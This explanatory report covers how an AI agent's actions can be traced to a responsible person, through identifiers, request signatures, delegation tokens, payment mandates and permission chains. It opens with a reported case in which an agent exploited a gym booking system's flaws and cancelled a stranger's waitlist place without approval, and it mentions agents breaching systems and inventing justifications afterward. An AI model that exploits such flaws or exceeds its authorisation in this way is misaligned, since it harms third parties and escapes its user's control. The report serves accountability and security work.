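# Tracing an AI Agent's Actions to Its User for Legal Responsibility

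## What it means to trace an agent's action to a person

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, buying, writing files or sending messages. Tracing an agent's action means identifying the person or organisation responsible for it. Part of this work is technical and relies on identifiers, login records and logs. The rest is legal, because a court cannot fine or imprison software and someone has to decide whose act it was. A small Australian case from 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties.

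### The gym booking

In April 2026 a man in Melbourne wanted a place in a gym class that often filled up. He had been experimenting with OpenClaw, free open-source software that lets an AI model carry out tasks in a person's messages, calendar and online accounts. He ran it on Anthropic's model Claude and gave it instructions over WhatsApp. Australia's ABC News published the story on 10 August and called him only Andrew. A BBC report, carried by SigmaLive as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, gave his surname as Bird and the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

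The agent booked the class for Andrew. It also discovered that the booking system accepted reservations months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, and used the flaw to book him in. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for an upcoming class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, and that Andrew was now third.

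Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explained that the booking company's API, the interface through which other programs send it commands, blocked attempts to make a reservation or join a waitlist on another member's behalf but had no such check on cancellations. The agent could therefore remove the stranger but not put them back, and the stranger could rejoin only at the end of the queue. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the agent apologised for making a live API call when a dry run would have been enough. Andrew then had it draft an email telling the software company about the flaw, read the draft and told the agent to send it. In the published accounts, that email is the only step he reviewed before it happened. Nobody appears to have contacted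 the person who lost the place, whom Andrew could identify only by a string of letters and digits.

A day after the ABC's story, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, issued an advisory. It described the removal as achieving what the user had requested, but in an unintended way that he had not explicitly approved and that the agent could not reverse.

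The accounts disagree about whether the agent removed the stranger before or after Andrew asked about the waitlist, and the order matters. The Next Web, citing the ABC, says the cancellation came first, as an unprompted test. The BBC and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describe it as a consequence of his question, and the directorate's wording fits that order better. If the cancellation came first, the agent was acting only on a general wish for gym classes. If it came second, Andrew had asked for a result that the gym offered no legitimate way to get, and the security researcher Florian Roth criticised the coverage on that ground. The timestamps on the full WhatsApp thread would probably settle the matter. Andrew has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined to speak to the BBC.

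There is also little independent confirmation. The booking company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not reply. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported considerable public scepticism because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, did not dispute the story. He told the magazine that other agent software could have done the same, but that the newest models from the leading companies would usually refuse.

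### The people involved

In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a white paper that sorted out who is who when an agent acts. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, distinguished the developer of the model, the deployer of the larger system built on it, the user who sets the goal, and the third parties the agent meets along the way. For tracing it helps to divide the makers a little more finely, because different companies hold different records:

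- The user gives the agent its task, and the agent acts on the user's behalf.
- The deployer configures and runs the agent.
- The developer builds the agent software.
- The model provider hosts the underlying AI model and records calls to it against an account.
- A third party is anyone the agent deals with or harms who is neither its user nor one of its makers.

Andrew was both deployer and user, since he set up OpenClaw himself and then gave it the task. Steinberger was the developer and Anthropic the model provider. The gym, the company behind its booking software and the member who lost a place were third parties. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, assigns similar roles. Its *Andrew Bird* entry lists him as deployer, Anthropic and Steinberger as developers, and the removed member among those harmed.

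In commercial products, the roles are spread across more organisations. In Shavit and colleagues' example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI supplies the model and some of the systems around it, another company builds the app, and a customer says which meetings to arrange. OpenAI and the app company share the deployer's role. The amount of responsibility each role carries also varies. The researchers suggest that when an agent makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the user if the user is a hospital doctor, and more on the deployer if the agent is a consumer app marketed for self-diagnosis.

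### Attribution, accountability and liability

Everyday speech does not separate factual attribution from legal attribution, but this report does. Factual attribution means showing which agent, account and person an action came from. Legal attribution means applying a rule of law that treats the action as a given person's own or makes that person responsible for it.

In the gym case, there is a good deal of factual attribution but almost no legal attribution. The agent reported what it had done, and its user told the story to the ABC, a national broadcaster. But when the ABC asked Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, who would be liable, he could only list candidates: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, and even the operator of the vulnerable booking system. The software itself cannot be liable because only a legal person can be, meaning a human being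 or a body such as a company. In Delaney's view, liability would depend on what the user had authorised, what risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. Existing law might apply to a reckless user or a business that supplied a defective service.

The person accountable for an outcome has to explain it and see that somebody deals with it, whether or not a court would order anything. An organisation can decide in advance who this is. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* standard requires government bodies to assign a human to be accountable for their agents' decisions. Liability is narrower. It means a legal duty to compensate someone or exposure to a legal penalty. A purchasing manager may be accountable within the firm for everything its buying agent orders without personally owing the suppliers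 anything. A firm may also be liable for an agent that it never assigned anyone to watch.

Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, because otherwise nobody in particular has an incentive to prevent it. This is a proposal, and nobody has yet named such a person or organisation for the lost place on the waitlist.

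### Five questions

Anyone who starts from an observed act and wants to reach a legally responsible person has five questions to answer:

1. Which agent acted?
2. Whose account did it run on?
3. Which person stands behind that account?
4. What had that person authorised?
5. What does the law make of it?

The questions come in this order because each answer narrows the search for the next. An answer does not supply the next one, and a trace can stop at any point.

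Linking an agent to an account can be difficult. Anyone can download OpenClaw and connect it to a model of their choice, so a booking company that recognises OpenClaw's traffic has learned little about whose agent it is. There may also be several accounts involved. Andrew's agent depended on a gym membership, a WhatsApp number and access to Claude, and in another case those could belong to three different people. Even a large company may not recognise its own agents. Tuquero (2026) recounts in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that, after the intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took longer to realise that its agents were responsible than Hugging Face had taken to detect the attack.

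An investigator who traces an agent's action to an account may still have the wrong person. Agents usually authenticate with secret keys or tokens. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes how sharing one key among several agents, or protecting it badly, lets someone who steals it act under a trusted identity and leave logs that look legitimate.

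Even when both the agent and the person are known for certain, what the person had authorised can remain unclear, as it does with Andrew. The agent's technical permissions are a poor guide to it. In one scenario in the directorate's guidance, an agent installs software updates on a company's devices and has broad access to their files for that purpose. An insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The company could know exactly which agent deleted the logs and who typed the request, and still have to distinguish what the software let the agent do from what that employee was entitled to ask for.

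Finally, people may agree on what the user asked for and still disagree about who should bear the loss. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Everyone would agree that the user didn't want the ticket, but each party could blame the others. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before purchases, the user could have chosen not to let an unreliable system make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues add that, in the worst case, the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

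### Why agents are harder to trace than ordinary software

If a conventional program cancelled a stranger's reservation, it would be because a programmer had written an instruction to do so, on purpose or by mistake. An investigator could find the instruction, see who wrote it and run the program again to reproduce the cancellation. With an agent, the human supplies a goal and the model works out the steps. Axios observed that in dozens of recent breaches, people had set the objective while the agents improvised the means. In Andrew's case, probably no human decided to cancel that reservation, so an investigator who looks for the decision in the usual places will not find it.

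Running the agent again may not help either. According to the directorate's guidance, identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because the models are partly random and partly because the material the agent sees changes. Agents also start secondary tasks, create sub-agents and pass work down chains that their operators cannot always see. In one example from the guidance, a payment goes wrong after one agent plans it, another retrieves the information and a third carries it out. Each agent works within a limited scope, and it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

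Several parties hold the evidence. For the gym booking, the conversation is on Andrew's phone, whatever OpenClaw recorded is on the machine that ran it, and Anthropic would have the calls to its model. The booking company would have the cancellation request as its server received it, and the company or the gym could match the string of letters and digits to a name. A full reconstruction needs most of these records, but their holders have different reasons for keeping them private, and the member who lost the place, who has the strongest complaint, has none of them.

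Recording more only partly solves the problem. The directorate points out that agents' logs grow very large and are often repetitive and loosely structured, and that the tools an agent uses may operate outside the monitored part of the system.

Much of what the public knows about the gym case comes from the agent's own messages. Some of what it wrote can be checked: if the server really refused its attempts to put the stranger back, the booking company's logs should contain the refusals. Its statement that it had cancelled the reservation as a test is harder to check. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasons, and that even the reasoning a model writes down as it works may not be what led to the action. The agent's account of its motive is therefore weak evidence, although the motive bears directly on whether it was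 carrying out Andrew's request or doing something he had never raised.

### Where the idea comes from

Statutes from around 2000 already provided for contracts that "electronic agents" make without a person reviewing each one. The call to make AI agents traceable is more recent. Shavit and colleagues included "attributability" among the seven practices they proposed in 2023. They suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, with information about the user it acts for. Their main aim was deterrence, since a criminal whom nobody can stop from using an agent to run a scam may still be discouraged if the scam is likely to be traced back.

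They did not want identifiers to be compulsory everywhere, because universal identification would make it easy to watch what people do with AI. Instead, a third party could demand an identifier before a high-stakes dealing, such as one involving money or private data, and turn away an agent without one. They also recognized that criminals have a strong incentive to forge identifiers, and that some victims never deal with the agent, so they cannot ask for one. The gym member was such a victim. The booking company could have demanded an identifier from Andrew's agent, but was unlikely to think of doing so for a gym class waitlist, where the stakes are low.

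## Identifying the agent and the person behind it

An identifier for an AI agent is a string of characters that refers to it, as a tail number refers to one aircraft. It helps a trace only if people know what it refers to, which could be the model, the agent software or one particular run of that software. In the gym case, the name of the model or software wouldn't identify the run that cancelled a stranger's place, because it would fit many other people's agents. Andrew's gym membership wouldn't identify the run either, because he could use it without any agent.

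### What an identifier names

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's continuous session with it. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently because their users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them, so an investigator needs to tell them apart. Existing labels do this badly. A user account separates one user's activity from another's but groups together all the agents that one user runs. An API token, the secret string that a program presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only at that service.

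The simplest identifier in the proposal has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. All sessions with the same version of an assistant share the system part, and each session has its own instance part. The system part changes if the company changes the underlying model. Sessions can stop, resume and split, so the company needs rules for these cases. Chan and colleagues suggest that a session should keep its identifier when a user saves and reopens it, since its history still matters. If the user regenerates an answer and continues both versions of the conversation, each branch should have its own identifier and a link to the original.

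Such links are most useful when an agent creates other agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to run phone scams. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different AI companies. Each one makes calls through a telephone company, which stores the sub-agent's identifier with its call records. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the AI companies, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

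The researchers concede that the police could ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses, and that identifiers might only save time. A user can also easily break the links by copying the text of an old session into a new one by hand.

### What comes with an identifier, and who can see it

An identifier becomes more informative when someone attaches details to it, such as the deployer's name, documentation about the system, a list of past incidents, or a certificate from an auditor who has checked the session for signs of hijacking. Chan and colleagues mostly assume that the deployer issues the identifier, because the deployer can see when a new session begins.

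Anyone who relies on the information attached to an agent's identifier has to trust whoever wrote it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. It cites a study that found that websites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Likewise, a certificate attached to an agent's identifier could be worthless even if the identifier is genuine.

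Different parties can also see different parts of the record. A website would receive the identifier with the agent's request, and a regulator might later obtain it from the website's files. The deployer could withhold the user's verified name from websites and release it only to the authorities. The 2024 proposal includes such selective disclosure, but Chan and colleagues warn that it is hard to stop a recipient from passing the name on.

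### How an agent signs its requests

Browsers and bots identify themselves to websites in the User-Agent field of a web request, but anyone can fake it. Internet addresses are a little harder to fake, but they may point to a cloud company instead of the agent's operator, because operators often rent addresses from these companies.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a replacement called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, and Major works at Google. The text became a working-group draft on 1 September 2026 and is unfinished, but some operators already use earlier versions.

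The scheme relies on a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner uses a private key to produce signatures and keeps it secret, while anyone can use the matching public key to check them. Suppose that a company runs a booking agent for its customers, and that the agent visits a gym's website:

1. The company creates the two keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard location on its own website. The directory can also show when the key becomes valid and when it expires.
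2. A customer asks for a class. The agent prepares a web request and signs part of it with the private key. The signed part must include the gym's web address, the location of the company's directory, the time of signing and an expiry time. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts just over three.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra fields, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the location of the directory.
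4. The gym's server fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and uses a fingerprint in the request to find the right key.
5. The server checks the signature against that key. If they match, the gym can log the company's address as the source of the request and decide whether to let it through.

The gym and the company need no earlier relationship and never share a secret. The server can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

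### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the company's private key signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol does not authenticate human users.

If thousands of customers use the booking service, their agents may all sign with the same key, so the gym would learn only which company to ask. The company would then have to find the customer in its own records. The protocol allows an agent to sign additional fields, so the company could make this search easier by including a session identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues propose.

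Even the company's name is only as reliable as the web address behind it. A well-known firm's address can be traced directly to the firm, but a less scrupulous operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

The signature may also not prove what the agent asked for. The minimum version covers the gym's address but not the specific page, the type of request or its contents. Until the signature expired, anyone who intercepted a signed request to book a class could reuse it on a request to cancel one, so the signature alone may not prove who cancelled a reservation. To tie the signature to a particular cancellation, the agent would have to sign those details as well. The draft makes this optional, partly because most automated traffic only fetches pages and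 the extra work would slow it down.

If someone steals the private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its directory, but it cannot alert websites that have saved a copy. In the draft's example, a website may keep its copy for a day, so the thief could keep signing as the company for that long.

A website that saves keys without recording where they came from can attribute a request to the wrong company. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on the attacker's own site and a gym's server saves only the key. The attacker then signs a request with that key but names an innocent company's directory. The server recognises the key and logs the innocent company as the source of the request. That company cannot detect the mistake, because the server never contacts its directory. The draft therefore requires websites to store each key with the address that supplied it.

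### From the account to a person

Once a trace reaches an account, someone has to connect the account to a person or an organisation. Chan and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding, which means checking who a person is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to car registration, where the plate shows a number and a registry connects the number to a driver. The link is useful even when the person is not fully responsible. If an employee uses an agent at work, the company and a manager who reviews the agent's actions may share responsibility.

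Banks already have to verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer rules, so a payment an agent makes from a bank account leads back to a verified customer. Other services know their users only by a pseudonym, so an agent's actions there lead only to that pseudonym. Even a bank's check establishes only who opened the account, and someone else may have been using it when the agent made the payment.

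Organisations usually assign an owner to each agent. Forkast's *What is agent identity* gives the example of a company that deploys an agent to compare suppliers' quotes and generate purchase orders. The company registers the agent, gives it a cryptographic identity, and records the procurement director as its human owner. The identity could come from SPIFFE, a standard for issuing certificates to running programs. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, reports that standards bodies have mostly chosen to treat agents as programs rather than users. It also describes AIMS, a scheme whose credentials identify both the agent and the person or organisation that owns it.

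The owner listed in such a register is not necessarily the user. A procurement director may own an agent that a junior buyer instructs, and a supplier with a complaint might need to know about both. The owner is still a good place to start. Surace, a commentator quoted in an Enterprise Security Tech report on official security guidance, argued that every agent should have an owner because somebody needs to approve what it can do and which systems it can access.

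Identity binding can keep the user's name private. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, as internet service providers do when they hand over customer information in a criminal investigation. A website would then see a pseudonymous identifier, and an injured person would have to persuade the intermediary to name the user, or a court to order it. Chan and colleagues do not settle who should be able to ask for the user's identity or on what grounds.

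### Where the link breaks

In August 2026, *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described several common practices that make it hard to tell who or what acted. The first is users sharing their passwords with agents. The agent's login then looks like the user's, and the website may have no way to detect that an agent was involved. Many agents instead use long-lived API keys, which developers often leave unprotected in configuration files and logs. If five employees and three agents share one key, the service's records cannot show which of them sent a request.

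An agent that runs under the user's own computer account creates a similar problem. It can open the user's files and run commands with the user's permissions, so the computer's records may list the agent's actions as the user's. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to keep people from credibly denying what they did. If a folder is deleted, an employee could falsely blame the agent, or could have trouble proving that the agent did it. NIST suggests limiting what the agent can reach by confining it to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer.

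Because a key proves neither who is operating an agent nor that its code is unaltered, *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a system that checks the operator biometrically, records identities on a blockchain and produces a mathematical proof of which program ran. The researchers built a working prototype. The system could make a stolen key much less useful, but only if the services that agents deal with require this kind of proof.

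People can also lend or rent out their genuine identities. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues expect some reluctance to do this, because a borrower could ruin the lender's reputation. They compare the remaining problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, where a shop can check the buyer's identity and still not know who will drink it. Theft is worse for the person named, because an attacker whose agent poses as someone else's could send spam or break into computers, and the innocent user might lack the money or expertise to show that the identifier was faulty. The researchers conclude that investigators should probably not treat an identifier as conclusive evidence or rely on it alone.

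Finally, the person running an agent may have no reason to identify it. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no separate deployer to issue an identifier, and a scammer has good reason to avoid one. Established companies may also decline, as the AI search company Perplexity did when asked to label its agent. Chan and colleagues suggest making identifiers easy to obtain, as Let's Encrypt did for website security certificates by making them free and automatic. Services could then restrict agents without identifiers. This might persuade home users to get one, but a scammer could still pass the agent off as a human visitor, and investigators would have to trace it without an identifier.

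### Should identification be compulsory?

One response to unregistered agents is to require identification by law. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues expand on Shavit and colleagues' objection about surveillance. They write that losing anonymity can expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and reduce the expression of new ideas. Even the threat of losing it may be enough to do harm.

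A pseudonymous identifier only partly protects the user's privacy. According to the 2024 paper, the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal who its user is. If an agent runs for months under one identifier, companies could track it across sites, as they track people with cookies, and infer the user's preferences. Hackers could also steal the database that links identifiers to accounts, or an overreaching government could demand it.

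Those who favour identification reply that it can be limited. A website might learn only that a real person is behind the agent, while an intermediary keeps the person's name. Legislatures and courts have already accepted that the authorities sometimes need to identify internet users, even though such powers can be abused. Chan and colleagues would also limit any requirement to settings where an agent can do serious damage, such as large financial transactions or contacting people by phone. Elsewhere, they would still let agents without identifiers use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

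Keeping names from websites addresses the risk of public exposure. It does much less to protect a whistleblower whose agent sends documents to a newspaper, because the scheme depends on a database, and anyone who can compel the intermediary can use it to find the source. The case for a narrow requirement is stronger. A bank already knows its customers, so asking their agents for an identifier before a large transfer tells the bank little it doesn't already know. A general requirement would create many new records about law-abiding users, while the people most worth tracing would look for ways around it.

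### Where the standards stand

NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but its work on agent identity has not yet produced a standard. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible project. The paper asks basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the human who delegated the permissions.

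The paper drew over 600 formal responses and the centre's demonstration project is "planned", according to the description of a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Meanwhile, NIST has published two blog posts, the August one on common failures and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which appeared on 27 October.

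The project concentrates on businesses, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explained when the paper came out. A business can decide which agents to register and what credentials to give them, but a gym can't do this for the agents its members run at home. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder, because a company may struggle to distinguish a customer from an agent using the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would belong to an agent but remain tied to its user. In August NIST said this work was in its early phases.

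The use of agent identifiers is hard to measure. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to 1, and in some cases by as much as 144 to 1. These figures include service accounts, API tokens and automated workflows as well as AI agents, so they show how much there is to track but not how many agents a third party could identify. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, called for digital identities for AI agents in August 2026 and said that the government did not yet have a unified system for establishing them across its agencies.

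## Proving what the user authorised

The booking company in the gym case may be able to show that a cancellation came from Andrew's agent, but it can't show from its records whether he had allowed it. For that, the agent would have needed to present evidence of Andrew's permission that the company's server could check before cancelling anything. A delegation credential is meant to provide this evidence. It is a signed, machine-readable statement that a named user lets a named agent do certain things for a certain time.

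### Why sharing a password isn't enough

A customer who wants an agent to book gym classes can give it their password to the gym's website. The gym's records then don't show which of them acted, and the agent can do everything the customer can, including changing the payment card and closing the account. The login doesn't show what the customer asked the agent to do, which may have been only to list class times. To withdraw the agent's access, the customer has to change the password.

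Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a survey in which 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% used a shared or generic service account, and 36% gave an agent its own identity. Many used several of these methods. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell their agents' actions from their people's.

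Mistaking an agent for its user can do harm even when nobody misuses the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose agent logs into a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. As it would for the doctor, the portal opens the whole patient file, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can process only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had identified the agent and its limitations, the portal could have prompted a human to review the video.

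### Naming both the user and the agent

Websites already use the OAuth 2.0 standard to let a user approve one online service's access to an account at another without sharing a password. In South and colleagues' example, a traveller wants an online calendar to read an itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in and approves the request, and the calendar receives an access token, a string that lets it read the itinerary for a limited time. The calendar never receives the password, and the traveller can cancel its access without affecting anything else.

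An ordinary access token may still fail to show who is using it. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published in January 2020, offers a way to put both parties in the token. For a gym booking it would work like this:

1. The agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens. One represents the user and the other proves the agent's own identity.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this user.
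3. The server issues a new token with the user in its subject field, "sub", and the agent in its actor field, "act".
4. The agent presents the new token to the gym, which can record that the agent made the booking and that it did so for the user.

The actor field is optional. The standard also allows what it calls impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. The gym then learns no more about who is acting than it would from a password, although the token may allow fewer actions and expire sooner.

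### What the credential contains

South and colleagues proposed a fuller version for AI agents, which uses three tokens. The user's ID token comes from an identity provider, such as the company behind a "sign in with" button. An agent ID token describes the agent, much like the identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose. The user then signs a new kind of token, a delegation token, which contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each of the other two. If someone moved the permission to a different user or agent, the fingerprints would no longer match.

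Suppose that a gym member lets an agent book classes for up to $50 each until Friday night. The credential would need these fields:

| Field | Gym example | What is unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The member, by reference to their ID token | Whose permission it is |
| Agent | The booking agent, by reference to its ID token | Which agent may use the permission |
| Permitted actions | Book classes | Whether the agent may also cancel them |
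| Limits | $50 a class, at this gym | How much the agent may spend, and where |
| Expiry | Friday at midnight, or earlier if the member withdraws permission | Whether the permission still applies |
| Signature | Made with the member's private key | Whether someone invented or altered the other fields |

The token can also hold a summary of the agent's goal and an address where the gym can send records of the agent's actions. Before accepting a booking, the gym's server would verify the signature, match the fingerprints to the other two tokens, check that the permission had not expired and check that the request was within the limits. A request to cancel a reservation would fail that last check.

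South and colleagues want the signature to ensure that the user knowingly granted the listed privileges, but it shows only that the user's key signed these fields. The user may have tapped "approve" without reading them, or someone else may have approved them on the user's unlocked phone. Still, a gym with this record is in a far better position than one with only a password login, because the member would have to explain the signature.

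### The state of the standards

The IETF has many proposals for applying these ideas to agents. At a June meeting on OAuth, a participant reported counting 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation (IETF, 2026). The participant had asked Claude to find and evaluate the drafts because there was too much for one person to read. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone updates it, so publication alone is weak evidence that software companies will adopt it.

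*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026) describes how to combine existing standards for use with agents. The draft defines AIMS, the agent identity scheme discussed earlier. Its six named writers work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. By September, the IETF working group responsible for the identities of running programs had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

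Kasselman and colleagues require an agent that acts for a user to obtain delegated permission. The service should consider the user when deciding whether to allow a request, and should record the user in the audit trail. They call static, long-lived API keys an "antipattern". They forbid giving the underlying AI model access to the agent's credentials, so that nobody can trick the model into using or revealing them.

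Other drafts deal with narrower problems. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), which expired in February 2026, proposed that an application should name the specific agent when it asks for the user's consent, and that the agent should prove its identity when it collects the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that the actor field already exists, but systems represent actors inconsistently in different kinds of token, so a service may receive the agent's name in an unexpected form. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses token exchange to narrow an agent's permissions without adding fields. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several extensions so that evidence of the user's consent can accompany a chain of delegations.

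The IETF's *WG Review* of a proposed new charter for the OAuth group lists authorisation of automated agents, including those that cross organisational boundaries, among the group's future work. For now, the company that issues a token largely determines what an investigator can find in it.

### Following one purchase

Payments have one of the most detailed schemes for recording a user's permission, partly because banks and merchants already have procedures for deciding who pays when a customer disputes a charge. South and colleagues warn against giving an agent a card number and telling it to stay within a budget, because the limit would then depend on the agent understanding and following the instruction. They propose that the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit instead.

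Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in September 2025, adds signed documents called mandates. Suppose that a user wants a desk lamp for less than $80 and is at the screen when the agent finds one. Under the first published version, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent asks a merchant for the lamp. The merchant prepares a cart with the item, price, delivery address and refund terms, and signs it. The merchant is now committed to that offer.
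2. The user sees the cart on a trusted screen and approves it. The user's device signs the approval with a private key that it stores in secure hardware. The signed cart is the cart mandate.
3. The agent passes the payment to the merchant's payment processor. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the user's bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.
4. The bank approves the payment, and the merchant keeps the signed cart with its order records.

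If the user later denies ordering the lamp, the merchant can produce the signed cart. Whoever decides the dispute can verify the signature, see exactly what the user approved, and compare it with what the merchant delivered. The merchant would be responsible for sending the wrong lamp. If the right lamp arrived, the user would have to argue that someone else had used the device or that the screen had shown something different from what the device signed.

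The evidence is weaker when the user wants the agent to buy the lamp later, without asking again. In that case the user signs an intent mandate in advance. It can list acceptable merchants or products, require that the purchase be refundable and set an expiry date. It also contains a plain-language description of the request, which the agent writes and the user confirms. When the agent eventually buys something, the merchant has a general instruction from the user and a specific cart that the user never saw.

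If the mandate allows "a desk lamp for under $80" and the agent buys a bright pink one for $79, the purchase meets every condition. The user might reasonably complain if they had told the agent earlier that the lamp was for a law office, but that conversation isn't part of the mandate. The merchant would point to the signed description, and the dispute would then be about how the agent had summarised the user's wishes. Under the protocol, a merchant that is unsure can ask for the user to come back and confirm the cart. This gives the merchant better evidence, but the user loses the convenience that led them to delegate the purchase.

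### When an agent passes the task on

A user's agent may hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which may use another agent or tool. Each has permissions of its own, and some may be much broader than the user's. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing rules on agents while they run, states how these permissions should combine. Call the user p₀ and the agents that follow p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ. If A₀ is the set of things the user permits, A₁ the set of things the first agent may do, and so on, then the permission at the end of the chain is

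A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, or only what the sets have in common. Each additional agent adds another set, which can shrink the permission or leave it the same but never enlarge it. If the sets have nothing in common, the agents should stop.

Here is an invented example with two agents:

- The user, p₀, permits bookings of up to $50 each.
- The main agent, p₁, can make bookings and read the user's calendar. The company that runs it has capped each booking at $40.
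- A sub-agent, p₂, has its own key from the booking company. The key allows bookings at any price and can cancel anyone's reservation.

Only a booking of up to $40 is in all three sets. Suppose the class is full and the sub-agent tries to cancel a stranger's reservation. If the booking company checks only the sub-agent's key, it finds that the key is genuine and allows cancellations, so the stranger loses the place. Checking the whole chain would show the company that the user never permitted cancellations, and it would refuse.

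Checking only the two ends of the chain would stop this cancellation but would miss restrictions set in the middle. For example, the user and the sub-agent's key both allow a $45 booking, but the main agent's limit does not.

Besanson describes the cancellation problem as "authority escalation via tool capability". The tool accepts the sub-agent's credentials, so the sub-agent can do things that nobody earlier in the chain could have asked it to do. An agent under a strict rule can also hand the forbidden job to an agent that isn't bound by it. Besanson proposes that each sub-agent inherit the rules of the agent that called it. If the sub-agent lacks the information to apply a rule, an agent further up the chain must apply it before the action goes ahead.

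Existing tokens can only partly prove what the user authorised. The 2020 token exchange standard allows one actor field inside another, so a token can list every agent in the chain. But under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and the earlier actors are included just for information. The authorisation server therefore has to narrow the permissions each time it issues a new token. This works if the booking company accepts only such tokens, but not if the sub-agent can use its own key instead.

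Tasks may also need permission from several people. An employee may ask for a purchase that needs a manager's approval and money from the finance department. Besanson would require permission from all of them by default. An organisation would have to define any exceptions in advance, such as letting any one of several senior doctors approve an emergency action.

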